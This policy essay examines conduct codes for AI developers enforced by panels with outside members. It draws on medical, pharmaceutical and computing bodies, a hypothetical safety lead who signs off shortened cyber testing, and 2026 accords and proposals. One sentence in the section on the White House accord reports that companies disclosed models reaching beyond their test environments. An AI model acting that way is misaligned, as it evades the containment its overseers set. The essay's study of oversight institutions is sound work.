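# Conduct codes for AI developers enforced by panels with outside members

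## How a self-written code with an outside-membered panel works

A conduct code is a set of written rules of behaviour that people can be sanctioned for breaking. Doctors, drug companies, lobbyists and computing professionals all have one, often written by the people who must follow it. In a 2016 web page on professional ethics, the University of Oxford gives the usual reason for having codes: professionals have expertise that their clients and the public lack, bad work in their fields can do great harm, and a code commits them to competence and honesty. The university also warns that a public code can end up existing only for show.

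One answer to that worry is to let outsiders help judge breaches. The profession or group of companies that must follow the code (the *regulated body*) still writes the rules. An *enforcing panel* decides whether somebody broke them and what sanction follows, and it includes *external members*, who come from outside the regulated body. For AI, the regulated body would be the developers, either as companies or as individual staff. AI developers already have codes and oversight bodies, but no AI body seems to have both a panel of this kind and a public record of cases. The design therefore has to draw on other fields, and some of their practices fit AI better than others.

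### Firms, individuals, boards and panels

A code can bind individuals, firms or both. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a membership society for people who work in computing, applies to members personally, whoever employs them. The code of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) applies to companies, and a separate office, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), handles complaints. Together, the ABPI and PMCPA form a *self-regulatory organisation*, a private body that an industry runs or funds and that writes and enforces rules for its members. The PRCA (2025), the trade body for British lobbyists, requires both companies and individual professionals who join to follow its general code, and sets additional standards for those who try to influence government.

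The regulation of doctors in Britain is a less apt comparison. The General Medical Council (GMC) works under an Act of Parliament, and a doctor who loses registration cannot practise, whereas nobody needs a licence to train a language model. The medical example is good evidence of how outsiders can sit in a disciplinary process, but much weaker evidence of how much power an AI panel could have over developers.

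The governing board sets policy and makes appointments, while the enforcing panel decides cases. Some bodies give both jobs to the same people, as the ACM did in its 2022 procedure. In an association of companies, that would let a firm that disliked a ruling take it up with the directors it helped to choose. Under PMCPA's *1 Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority*, the opening section of its constitution, the chief executive reports to the ABPI's president on administration, but not on decisions in complaints. The president must also consult the chair of the appeal panel before setting any part of the chief executive's performance review that touches complaints. The board of the Association for Project Management appoints an assessor for conduct cases, who may not sit on the board, the conduct committee or the appeals committee (APM, 2024).

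The ABPI's control over appointments weakens its separation from the PMCPA's appeal panel. The ABPI's board appoints every member of the panel, though it must consult the government's medicines regulator, the MHRA, about the independent ones. Since May 2024, a governance committee of the ABPI has formally made those choices, according to PMCPA's *Information about membership of the Code of Practice Appeal Board* (2025).

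External members come in three kinds. A *lay member* does not belong to the profession being judged. A *community representative* speaks for people affected by the regulated body's work. An *independent expert* has technical or legal knowledge and no material tie to a regulated firm. The drug companies' appeal panel has all three kinds. PMCPA's *3 Code of Practice Appeal Board* lists one lay member, one member for the interests of patients, and seven people who count as experts: a legally qualified chair, three doctors, two pharmacists and a senior nurse. These nine outsiders sit with eight senior people from drug companies.

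A panel for AI developers might fill its lay seat with a retired magistrate, its community seat with someone from a school system that relies on the models, and its expert seat with an academic who designs model tests and holds no shares in a developer. The expert seat looks hardest to fill, since many people who can read test logs have worked for the companies that produce them. The PMCPA has the same problem with its own staff, and keeps anyone who once worked for a drug company out of that company's cases for at least three years.

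### The safety lead who signed

An *internal safety team* consists of employees of an AI developer who test its models, assess their risks and advise on (or sometimes decide about) training and release. They might check whether a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack, then report to executives on what they found and whether the safeguards are good enough for release. Their position under any conduct code is awkward. They are natural complainants because they are likely to see a breach before anyone else, and they are also witnesses because they know what happened in the weeks before a release. A member who signed the release form may well be the accused.

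In a hypothetical case, a developer's safety lead has a written plan for six weeks of tests on cyber misuse. A manager worried about the launch date cuts the testing to two weeks. The lead drops the slowest tests, tells the manager in a message that she would have liked more time, and signs a form stating that the evaluation supports release. Eight months later, outside researchers show that the model does what the dropped tests were meant to detect.

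Suppose also that the conduct code includes two rules. No individual may sign off an evaluation they know is incomplete, and no company may give its evaluators less time than their written plan calls for.

### Drafting, complaint and screening

The outcome of the case depends largely on how the second rule was drafted years earlier. Had the companies written "adequate time" instead, two weeks might have been enough. Industry members usually control the drafting. The PMCPA (2026) spent 2025 discussing changes to its complaints procedure with a working group of ABPI companies, then opened its proposals to public comment. The changes still need approval from the appeal panel, the ABPI's board and a general meeting of the ABPI. Outsiders can comment, and those on the appeal panel have a say, but the industry holds the final vote. Outsiders have a larger role in the lobbyists' codes at the PRCA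 (2024), where three of the five members of the committee that determines the codes, including the chair, are independent.

Somebody then has to complain, who could be a junior tester, the outside researchers, a rival company or the lead herself. The complaint may be rejected simply because it is late. Under its procedure as it stood in 2022, the ACM normally requires a complaint within 180 days of the violation, and the chair of its ethics committee has sole discretion over later ones. A complaint made after eight months would miss that deadline. It would be well within the two-year limit that the PMCPA has piloted since June 2025, under which it has turned away three complaints.

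For the junior tester, the bigger worry is the employer. The PMCPA accepts anonymous complaints, though it warns that anonymous evidence may carry less weight, and it keeps the names of individual complainants confidential. Under a December 2023 consultation draft of its procedure, however, staff would ask complainants about their interests in the matter, such as whether they worked or had worked for the company, and would pass the answer on to the company. That answer would reveal little in a drug company with thousands of staff, but it could nearly identify someone on a safety team of six. The ACM treats retaliation against a good-faith complainant as a breach of its code, which helps if the person retaliating is a member.

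The next step is screening, which is easy to overlook because rejections at this stage are not visible. At the ACM, the ethics chair, acting alone, may rule a complaint out of scope. The chair and the chief executive may also decline a complaint about a dispute in which another organisation has "a more substantial interest". The lead's employer seems to fit that description well, so the ACM could leave the matter to the company that cut the testing time.

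Other bodies separate screening from hearing. The National Association of Realtors' *Ethics Hearing Checklist with Administrative Time Frames* describes a system for American estate agents in which a grievance committee screens complaints, a separate panel hears them, and a complainant can appeal a dismissal to the board of directors rather than to an outsider. At the PMCPA, a staff member called the case preparation manager screens complaints, and a complainant whose case the manager refuses can go to an independent referee, whose decision is final. An outsider who reviews refused complaints may matter more than one at the hearing, because a panel never sees the complaints that screening removes.

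### Investigation, charge and hearing

Proving the invented case would require the original test plan, the shortened one, the manager's instruction and the lead's reply, all of which the company holds. The PMCPA says it is not an investigatory body. It asks the company for a complete response and can seek evidence from third parties, but the complainant must prove the case on the balance of probabilities. A rival drug company can often do that with a copy of a misleading advertisement. The outside researchers in the AI case have only the model's behaviour, which does not show who shortened the tests.

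ACM investigators may interview the complainant, the accused and witnesses, and review the documents those people provide. They may also consult subject experts, but only those who are members. In AI cases, an independent expert would probably be most useful at this step, since somebody has to judge whether the dropped tests would have caught the problem.

The charge formally states which rule the accused may have broken. At the GMC, according to the law firm Keystone Law, two case examiners, one medically qualified and one not, decide together whether to bring it. They read the whole file and the doctor's reply, and send the case on only if there is a genuine prospect that a tribunal would find the facts proved and the doctor's fitness to practise impaired. At the PMCPA, the case preparation manager decides whether there is a case to answer. Under the 2026 proposals, a complainant who objected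 when the manager struck out a clause could take the objection no higher than the PMCPA's own chief executive.

In the sign-off case, the choice of clause determines who the defendant is. Removing the rule about testing time leaves only the rule about signatures.

Hearings differ mostly in who gets a vote. The ACM's 2022 procedure gives outsiders no vote. Its governing council serves as the panel and needs three-fourths of all its members to find a breach, unless the accused accepts a smaller panel of three council members. Doctors go before a tribunal of three, with at least one doctor and one lay member, according to the judicial journal Tribunals (2016). Drug companies get a first ruling from the PMCPA's Code of Practice Panel, and the nine outsiders hear the case only on appeal. The appeal panel can call in further experts, but they have no vote under PMCPA's *4 Code of Practice Appeal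 Board*.

Whoever sits on the panel would have to decide what the lead knew when she signed. Her message that she "would have liked more time" could be a protest or a passing remark. A panel member from another AI company might say that every evaluator writes such messages, while a lay member might find it strange that anyone would write one and then sign.

### Sanction, publication and appeal

The ACM can sanction an individual with anything from a letter of admonishment to a ban on attending conferences to expulsion. An expelled member can still work in the field unless her employer cares about membership. Medical tribunals can put conditions on a doctor's work or stop it altogether. In 2015 they suspended 95 doctors in 239 outcomes and found no impairment in 38, according to the count in Tribunals. The panels choose sanctions using the GMC's *Sanctions guidance* (2024), which the GMC's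 governing council approved, so the council sets the scale and the panel applies it.

Firms face other sanctions. Medicines Australia requires member companies, under its constitution, to accept the complaints process of its *Code and Appeals Committee*. Medicines Australia's *Complaints Process for Industry* (2025) allows a fine of up to $100,000 for breach of one section of the code, which would hardly affect a large AI developer. Under the 2023 PMCPA draft, a company in breach had five working days to promise in writing, with its chief executive's authority, to stop the activity and take all possible steps to prevent a repeat. If patients might be at risk or the breach was serious, the panel also had to consider whether the company must suspend the activity during any appeal. The AI equivalent would be to withdraw the model during the appeal, which would hurt the developer far more than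 the fine. A trade association can also suspend a member, as the ABPI did to Novo Nordisk for two years in 2023, according to Lexis+.

The PMCPA publishes reports of its cases on its website. The ACM keeps proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can and may tell its membership only the result. An article in Communications of the ACM notes the argument that the society should be more forthcoming about the violations it finds. In the sign-off case, a published report would show safety leads at every other developer how a panel judges two weeks of testing, while a confidential one would reach perhaps a dozen people.

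Codes differ on who may appeal. At the ACM, only the person under sanction can appeal, formerly to the president and later to an ACM Appeals Committee, whose decision is final. The junior tester who thinks the outcome too lenient cannot appeal. In the PMCPA's system, either side may appeal.

Medicine adds a *government backstop*, a public authority that can approve, change or replace a private body's rules or decisions (though the GMC is not really private). The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the health regulators, can challenge a lenient sanction in court, as it did in *PSA v GMC* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2023). The GMC can also challenge its own tribunal's sanctions. In *General Medical Council & Anor v Dr Andre J Grajn* (Tipples, 2026), it argued that a twelve-month suspension was not enough. Pending reforms would also let the Professional Standards Authority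 ask for revisions to some decisions by case examiners, before any tribunal sits.

### Whom the code binds

If the code binds only the lead, she can be accused under it but her manager cannot, unless he is also a member. The company is not a party to the case, but it holds all the evidence. It may help her, or it may let her take the blame and replace her with someone who signs more quickly. Her best defence is that somebody else made the decision, but even if the panel fully believes her, it has nobody else to sanction.

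If the code binds only the firm, the company answers for the two weeks and the lead is a witness, whose message to the manager is evidence against her employer. The panel cannot punish her, but the company can, under its employment rules and without the panel seeing it. The company could also leave the scheme. The PMCPA acknowledges that drug companies can currently leave in the middle of a case without making any commitment to it about the complaint, and has proposed to hold them liable for any complaint received before they go. A drug company that leaves is still subject to statutory regulation, but how much law would apply to an AI developer depends on the country.

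If the code binds both the lead and her employer, the panel can divide the blame between them, which makes them opponents. The company will cite her signature, and she will cite the manager's instruction. She would want her own lawyer and probably her own copies of the documents, which her contract may forbid her to keep.

The case raises two questions. The first is whether the arrangement creates accountability, meaning that outsiders can find out who cut the tests and that this person or company faces a consequence. The second is how it affects safety-team independence, the team's ability to reach, report and act on its findings without commercial or outside pressure. The next lead whose manager offers two weeks might refuse and cite the panel's ruling, or she might sign as before and be more careful about what she puts in writing.

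## The codes and oversight bodies AI developers have now

As of December 2026, a safety lead whose manager cut her testing time might be covered by a computing society's code of ethics, an accord her employer signed at the White House, and a set of principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles. As far as the public record shows, none of them would give her case a hearing at which outsiders vote. Each lacks something different, so it helps to compare them by who wrote the rules, who judges breaches, whether outsiders vote, and what sanctions can follow.

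### Codes that bind individuals

The rules that fit her case best come from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that adopted a code adapted from the ACM's in January 2019. Members should give "comprehensive and thorough evaluations" of computer systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's risks, members should keep reassessing it in use or not deploy it. They must report any issue that might result in major risk, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders fail to act. A separate clause makes it unethical for leaders to design or run a process that tends to enable violations. Together these clauses seem to cover the lead's signature and the manager's two-week schedule.

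AAAI's code devotes only a few lines to enforcement. The society's Executive Council, or a committee it appoints, "may" review a reported breach, and a member who broke the code may be suspended or expelled under the bylaws. The council that adopted the code therefore also decides who judges breaches, and the code reserves no place for outsiders.

A member who wants to report a breach must also work out what she may disclose. AAAI members should protect trade secrets and other confidential information unless it is evidence that somebody broke the law, an organisation's rules or the code, and even then they should show it only to "appropriate authorities". It is unclear whether AAAI is one. The lead could argue that it is and submit the original test plan, but her employer's lawyers would presumably cite her contract.

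The ACM has a much more detailed procedure, which gives a few officers most of the power. The council hearing, with its three-fourths vote, comes late, and many cases may never reach it. The chair of the ethics committee can open a case without a complaint, and may at any point consult the chief executive and offer the accused a private settlement. If there is no settlement, the chief executive or their appointees carry out a preliminary inquiry, which the ACM tries to finish within six months. The chair, in consultation with the chief executive, then decides whether the member broke the code. A hearing follows only if the member rejects the remedy the chair recommends. This is the 2022 procedure, and the ACM may have changed some steps since.

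The ACM's confidentiality rules would matter a great deal to somebody on a safety team. The ACM expects everyone involved in a case, including the complainant, to keep it confidential, and discussing it may itself breach the code. When the case is over, the chief executive tells participants to delete or destroy their documents about it, while the ACM keeps the key records for seven years. A junior tester who complained in the hope of creating a record that other people could see might end up with fewer documents than she had before.

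The ACM may also decline or postpone a complaint that is already the subject of a lawsuit or a government investigation. That is sensible for a small society with few investigators, but the ACM could then stay out of the most serious AI cases. Its procedure does not provide for publishing a count of complaints or findings, and the society does not seem to publish one elsewhere, so outsiders cannot tell how many AI developers it has disciplined, if any.

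The Australian Computer Society (ACS) takes complaints about its members from anyone. Under ACS's *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints*, the complainant submits a form with supporting evidence. A substantiated complaint goes to a Disciplinary Committee, which can impose sanctions, and in some circumstances the member can appeal. ACS does not say in this public summary who sits on the committee, so outsiders may or may not have a vote. Outside researchers could complain about the lead, but without the test plan they would have little evidence to submit.

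The harshest penalty any of these societies can impose on a member is expulsion. An engineer at an AI company needs no licence to work, so she would lose only a membership to list on her CV and perhaps some reputation, if anybody heard about it. The ACM can also ban a member from publishing in some or all of its journals and proceedings, which could badly hurt a young academic who needs those papers to get a job. The engineer's manager may have even less to fear, because people can run a testing schedule without joining a computing society, and a society can expel only its members.

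### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the best-known commitment by companies. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signing came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

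The accord has four layers:

- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, both for what they can do and for whether they behave as intended. The named risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems on their own.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
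- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that fixes happen.

This would be some improvement for the safety lead. Her team might well be the internal team, and it could then report to the board without going through the manager who has a launch date to meet. An external auditor who saw the original test plan could notice that four weeks of testing were missing. But the auditor would only report the gap, and the committee would only ask management to close it. Nobody would decide whether the manager had broken a rule, and a junior tester would have nowhere to send a complaint.

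According to an article in the National Law Review, the accord has no qualifications or independence standards for auditors, no testing methods, no duty to publish audit reports, no penalties and no federal agency to supervise compliance. A company can hire and pay whichever auditor it likes. The author thinks that such an auditor can still do a meaningful review, but that the system's credibility depends on safeguards the accord does not contain.

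The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts the free choice of auditor as an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing. That is a fair point about cost and flexibility, but free choice is a less convincing way to hold a company to account, since an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to go easy on the tests. A drug company before the PMCPA's appeal panel at least cannot pick the panel for its own case.

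On 3 December 2026, officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will put internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then each company "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee that reviews its compliance. The auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against.

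LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called these deadlines binding, while the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) called the accord nonbinding. The second description seems more accurate, because a company that promised to aim for a date has not broken its promise by missing it. LaCasse also notes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

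The White House's AI task force could become a government backstop. It formally adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and has told AI companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But there is no public list yet of what it could do to a company that failed to do so.

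The accord might also gain some force through consumer law. The Cato Institute repeats a suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, could punish companies that break public commitments. This would work best for simple promises. For example, a company that announced it would hire an auditor and never did has plainly misled people. It would work much worse for the promise of "robust" controls because, as Cato points out, no agency or document defines the word. The accord does not mention testing time, so the manager who cut testing from six weeks to two would probably avoid punishment by the FTC too.

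Cato worries more that the government might do too much. Since nobody has defined the sanctions, officials could choose their own, and Cato mentions export controls on Anthropic's models as an example of how far they might go. The accord also doesn't cover a new developer that never signed it, unless courts come to treat its terms as the normal standard of care. A written code with a fixed scale of sanctions would help with the first problem, because companies would know in advance what penalties a breach could bring.

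### The Dumfries House Principles and the Paris call

The Dumfries House Principles are newer and vaguer than the accord. In September 2026 King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks and published them on 4 December. The people who worked on them came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and charities (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). Outsiders therefore had a larger role in drafting them than in drafting the ACM's or AAAI's code. The King later spoke of robust debate and occasional disagreement, but because the talks were confidential, the public cannot tell who argued for what or who gave way.

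Under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment and be safe, honest and transparent by design. They also include the ideas that caution at the frontier is common sense, that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and that the benefits and burdens of AI should be shared fairly. Few people would object to these principles, but a breach would be very hard to prove. For example, a manager could cut a test from six weeks to two and sincerely believe that the model was still safe by design.

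Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders get behind AI principles* that the foundation did not intend the principles as a system of regulation, and they come without a judge or a sanction. It is less clear whether the companies have even promised to follow them. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, calls the companies signatories and says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Constantin writes only that people from the companies worked on the text, and The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes guidelines developed with the companies. The difference could matter later because a regulator or a journalist can hold a signature against a company as a public promise, which sending an employee to a drafting meeting is not.

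Two comments at the launch came closer to a usable rule than the principles did. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said that the people building AI are responsible for making sure that safety sets the pace of progress. If a panel enforced that as a rule, it would probably find that the manager in the invented case had broken it, since the launch date set the pace of the testing. Sir John Lazar, the president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, described roughly the work that a conduct code would have to do. He told Gibson that engineers now have to turn the principles into practice, which includes being clear about who is accountable at each stage from design to decommissioning.

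The commitments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026 are easier to check. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, and six governments agreed to it. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, to give early warnings, and to shut systems down when things go wrong. An outsider could check whether a company had allowed any independent testing, although "some" leaves the amount largely up to the company. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and nobody has explained how anyone would enforce the commitments.

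### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to go further. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that the three companies wanted to set up a standards body without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that The Next Web had not independently verified it. One news aggregator has described a joint body as formally announced in October, but the better-sourced reports describe only preparations, so SAFA is best treated as a plan.

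The companies had first asked for a body with federal oversight, but that idea stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed such a regulator, according to 李 (2026), *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which draws on The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more, so SAFA would start without federal oversight.

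Under the proposal, the new body would support outside testing of models before release and decide which models are advanced enough to need evaluation. It would also certify independent auditors, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made.

Some of this would fill gaps in the White House accord. If SAFA certified auditors, a company could no longer hire anyone it liked and call the audit independent. If SAFA spelled out the existing promises in enough detail, it might replace "robust" with a minimum number of weeks for cyber tests. The lead could then have shown her manager a rule instead of messaging him that she wanted more time.

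The working group has also not settled whether SAFA should test models itself, since a centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of that work, or who can join. Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, although SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Stan reports that the companies modelled SAFA on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms, but that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. This is the largest gap in the plan, because without a power to rule on breaches, SAFA would publish standards and certify auditors, but each company would decide for itself what to do about a bad audit.

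The reported candidates for its top jobs include people from outside the three companies, such as former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Some candidates had not yet been approached. The jobs are governing and advisory posts, and none of the reports mentions an enforcement panel.

The expert seat on such a panel could be hard to fill. Paul Christiano, one of the candidates for scientific adviser, advises the Commerce Department's testing centre and, according to 李, also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He may be an excellent adviser, but he could hardly count as independent in a case against OpenAI.

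Competition law is another obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the leading companies can coordinate on safety standards. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He worries that coordination would entrench the few companies already at the frontier, and 李 reports a similar worry about developers of open-source models. The companies would therefore need some tolerance from the FTC, which might also one day punish them for breaking the White House accord. Outside panel members might help, because a ruling against a smaller company would look less like collusion if its competitors had not made it alone.

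### Outsiders with corporate or legal power

Outsiders already have real power over AI developers in a few places, but they use it for purposes other than judging conduct under an industry's own code.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the company's board and advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society. CNA reported in October 2026 that the physicist Christopher Stubbs had joined the trust, whose members also include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. These outsiders vote, and a change of directors could affect Anthropic far more than a fine from a trade association.

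But the trust has a governing role, like a board. It chooses directors and, unlike a panel, does not hear complaints. If Anthropic employed the safety lead, the trustees could in time appoint directors who cared more about testing, without anyone ever finding out who had shortened the tests. The trust also has power over only one company.

American states have mostly turned to auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits by law, whereas the White House accord makes them voluntary. In California, the 2025 text of SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. An auditor with a legal mandate is harder for a company to ignore than one on a voluntary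 contract, but both only examine and report, and someone else has to decide how to act on their findings.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI was drafted by independent experts rather than, as is usual, by the companies it covers. Companies and civil society contributed comments, and the European Commission oversees the code. A company can sign it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A large developer would notice a fine of that size, but not the $100,000 maximum in the Medicines Australia process. Companies with the riskiest models still write their own safety frameworks under the code. The Commission, a public authority, judges compliance itself, without a panel of industry members and outsiders.

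On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation of their models and quickly report incidents. There is no draft law or start date yet. On the same day, the government accepted the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website.

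The law firm notes that the announcement does not cover limits on how officials may use the information in incident reports. This may be the most important detail for a safety team, because whoever writes a report could be giving officials evidence against her employer and perhaps herself. A panel that relied on company records would raise the same problem.

### Which arrangement comes closest

| Arrangement | Who wrote the rules | Who judges breaches | Do outsiders vote? | Possible sanction |
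|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM code | The society | Ethics chair, then the council or three of its members | No | Up to expulsion |
| AAAI code | The society, adapting the ACM's text | Executive Council or a committee it appoints | No guaranteed place | Suspension or expulsion |
| ACS code | The society | Disciplinary Committee | Not public | Sanctions by the committee |
| White House accord | Joint text of the White House and six companies | Nobody; auditors and a board committee review | No | None defined; perhaps FTC action |
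| Dumfries House Principles | Ditchley Foundation, with companies and others | Nobody | No | None |
| Paris call | Joint declaration of governments and companies | Nobody named | No | None known |
| SAFA (planned) | The body itself, founded by three companies | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | No conduct code | No rulings on conduct | Yes, on board appointments | New directors |
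| Illinois SB 315 | State legislature | Auditors examine; the state enforces | No panel | Set by state law |
| California SB 813 (2025 text) | Private bodies chosen by the state | The same private bodies | Left to each body | Loss of certificate |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts | European Commission | No mixed panel | Large fines under the AI Act |

Of the existing arrangements, the ACM's is the closest to a self-written code with outsiders on the panel. It has written rules, a hearing and a list of sanctions, and would mainly need to give some votes to people from outside the society. The ACS's might be closer still, if outsiders sit on its Disciplinary Committee. But the ACM can judge only individuals who chose to join, so it could not judge the lead's employer.

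The White House accord applies to the companies and involves outsiders who may see the test plan, but it gives those outsiders no say in any decision. SAFA might eventually have both rules written by companies and outsiders who help judge whether a company broke them. Its founders would first have to give it a panel and let the panel punish the companies that fund it. Nothing reported so far suggests that they have agreed to either.

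## The case for letting developers write the code and outsiders help judge it

Supporters of this arrangement argue that developers know the technology and can revise rules quickly, that people follow rules they helped to write, that outsiders on the panel stop colleagues from excusing one another, and that a code binding everyone removes the disadvantage of acting well when others don't. No single writer makes the whole case. Its parts come from a recent Harvard law graduate, three researchers in Norway and Germany, a Stanford philosopher and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who want somewhat different institutions.

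### Knowledge and speed

Judging whether two weeks of cyber testing was enough requires knowing how the company trained the model, how it ran the tests and which results would have been worrying. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that most of this knowledge is either a trade secret or know-how that only insiders have. A government would have trouble hiring those insiders. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts a good AI engineer's pay at about $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

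Rules for AI also go out of date quickly. Thomas notes that a framework written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. He prefers the procedure at FINRA, where minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, then has 60 days to reverse them. Rewriting a whole rule often takes a few months, which is still fast by a legislature's standards. In a June talk that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, asked for "fleet-footed" regulation for much the same reason.

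Companies that can revise their rules quickly may prefer not to. Thomas himself expects that an industry body left alone would write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. He would let the supervising agency request a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the industry's answer was inadequate. The speed he hopes for therefore depends on companies wanting to avoid a rule imposed by the agency.

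### Rules that the members wrote

A company that helped draft a rule on testing time can hardly complain later that it is impossible to follow, because its engineers presumably considered real schedules when they agreed to the wording. Thomas adds that companies have a reason to help draft the rules once they know the rules will bind them anyway.

Most of the collective-action argument comes from a 2021 paper on social dilemmas by Strümke and two colleagues. They also argue that professionals take their idea of proper conduct largely from their peers, whereas companies tend to look for loopholes in rules imposed on them.

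This is plausible, but neither Thomas nor the 2021 paper offers data on whether helping to write a rule makes people more likely to follow it. The people who must follow a code also aren't always the ones who drafted it. The manager who cut the safety lead's testing probably never attended a drafting meeting, and may think of the code as something the policy team agreed to. The argument seems stronger for a code that evaluators write for evaluators than for one that companies write for themselves.

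### Colleagues who judge one another

Thomas thinks an industry body for AI would have perhaps a dozen member companies. In a group that small, panel members from the industry would be inclined to believe the accused's excuses. They would often know her, and some would have worked with her or hope to hire her. A ruling that two weeks was too short would also apply to their own employers' next release.

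Industry members could also be too harsh. Thomas expects companies to want their rivals scrutinised, because each rule burdens some companies more than others and someone always gains from enforcing it. He counts this as an advantage, since it gives the body a motive to enforce its rules. But a person accused of breaking a rule might object to being judged by a competitor.

Outside members have no release schedule to protect and no rival to hurt. Thomas calls independent governors a primary defence against capture and against voting blocs of companies that own stakes in each other. He also cites the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, in which share dealers kept their trading margins wide. The SEC then required governing boards to include seats for the public. His argument concerns boards that set policy, so it applies to an enforcement panel only by analogy. If anything, it should be stronger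 there, because the panel judges a named defendant whom the insiders may like or dislike.

### Why a lone refusal fails

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai's *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) begins with a developer who finds that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing it might make the product perform worse. She can tell her managers, but they may ignore her or threaten to replace her. The paper defines a social dilemma as a situation in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but doing so would put individuals at such a disadvantage that they don't. Society wants ethical development, the company wants to make a profit and survive, and the developer mainly wants to keep her job, though she also has to live in the society that uses the product.

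The paper contains no numbers, but a game with invented ones illustrates its argument. Suppose only the safety lead and one other evaluator could sign the form that approves the shortened tests. Each values a job at 4 and a properly tested model at 2. If one refuses and the other signs, the company dismisses the refuser and promotes the signer, who values the promotion at 3. If both refuse, the company has to run the full six weeks of tests and keeps both evaluators. In each cell, the lead's payoff comes first.

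| | Other evaluator refuses | Other evaluator signs |
|---|---|---|
| Lead refuses | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| Lead signs | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

If the other evaluator refuses, the lead gets 6 by refusing and 7 by signing. If he signs, she gets 0 by refusing and 4 by signing. Signing is better for her in both cases, and the same is true for him. So they both sign and get 4 each, although they would have gotten 6 each if both had refused.

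A code that forbids signing adds an expected sanction of *s* for anyone who signs. If the other evaluator refuses, the lead gets 6 from refusing and 7 − *s* from signing, so she refuses when *s* is above 1. If he signs, she gets 0 from refusing and 4 − *s* from signing, so she refuses only when *s* is above 4. A sanction below 1 therefore changes neither evaluator's choice, and a sanction above 4 makes both refuse whatever they expect of each other.

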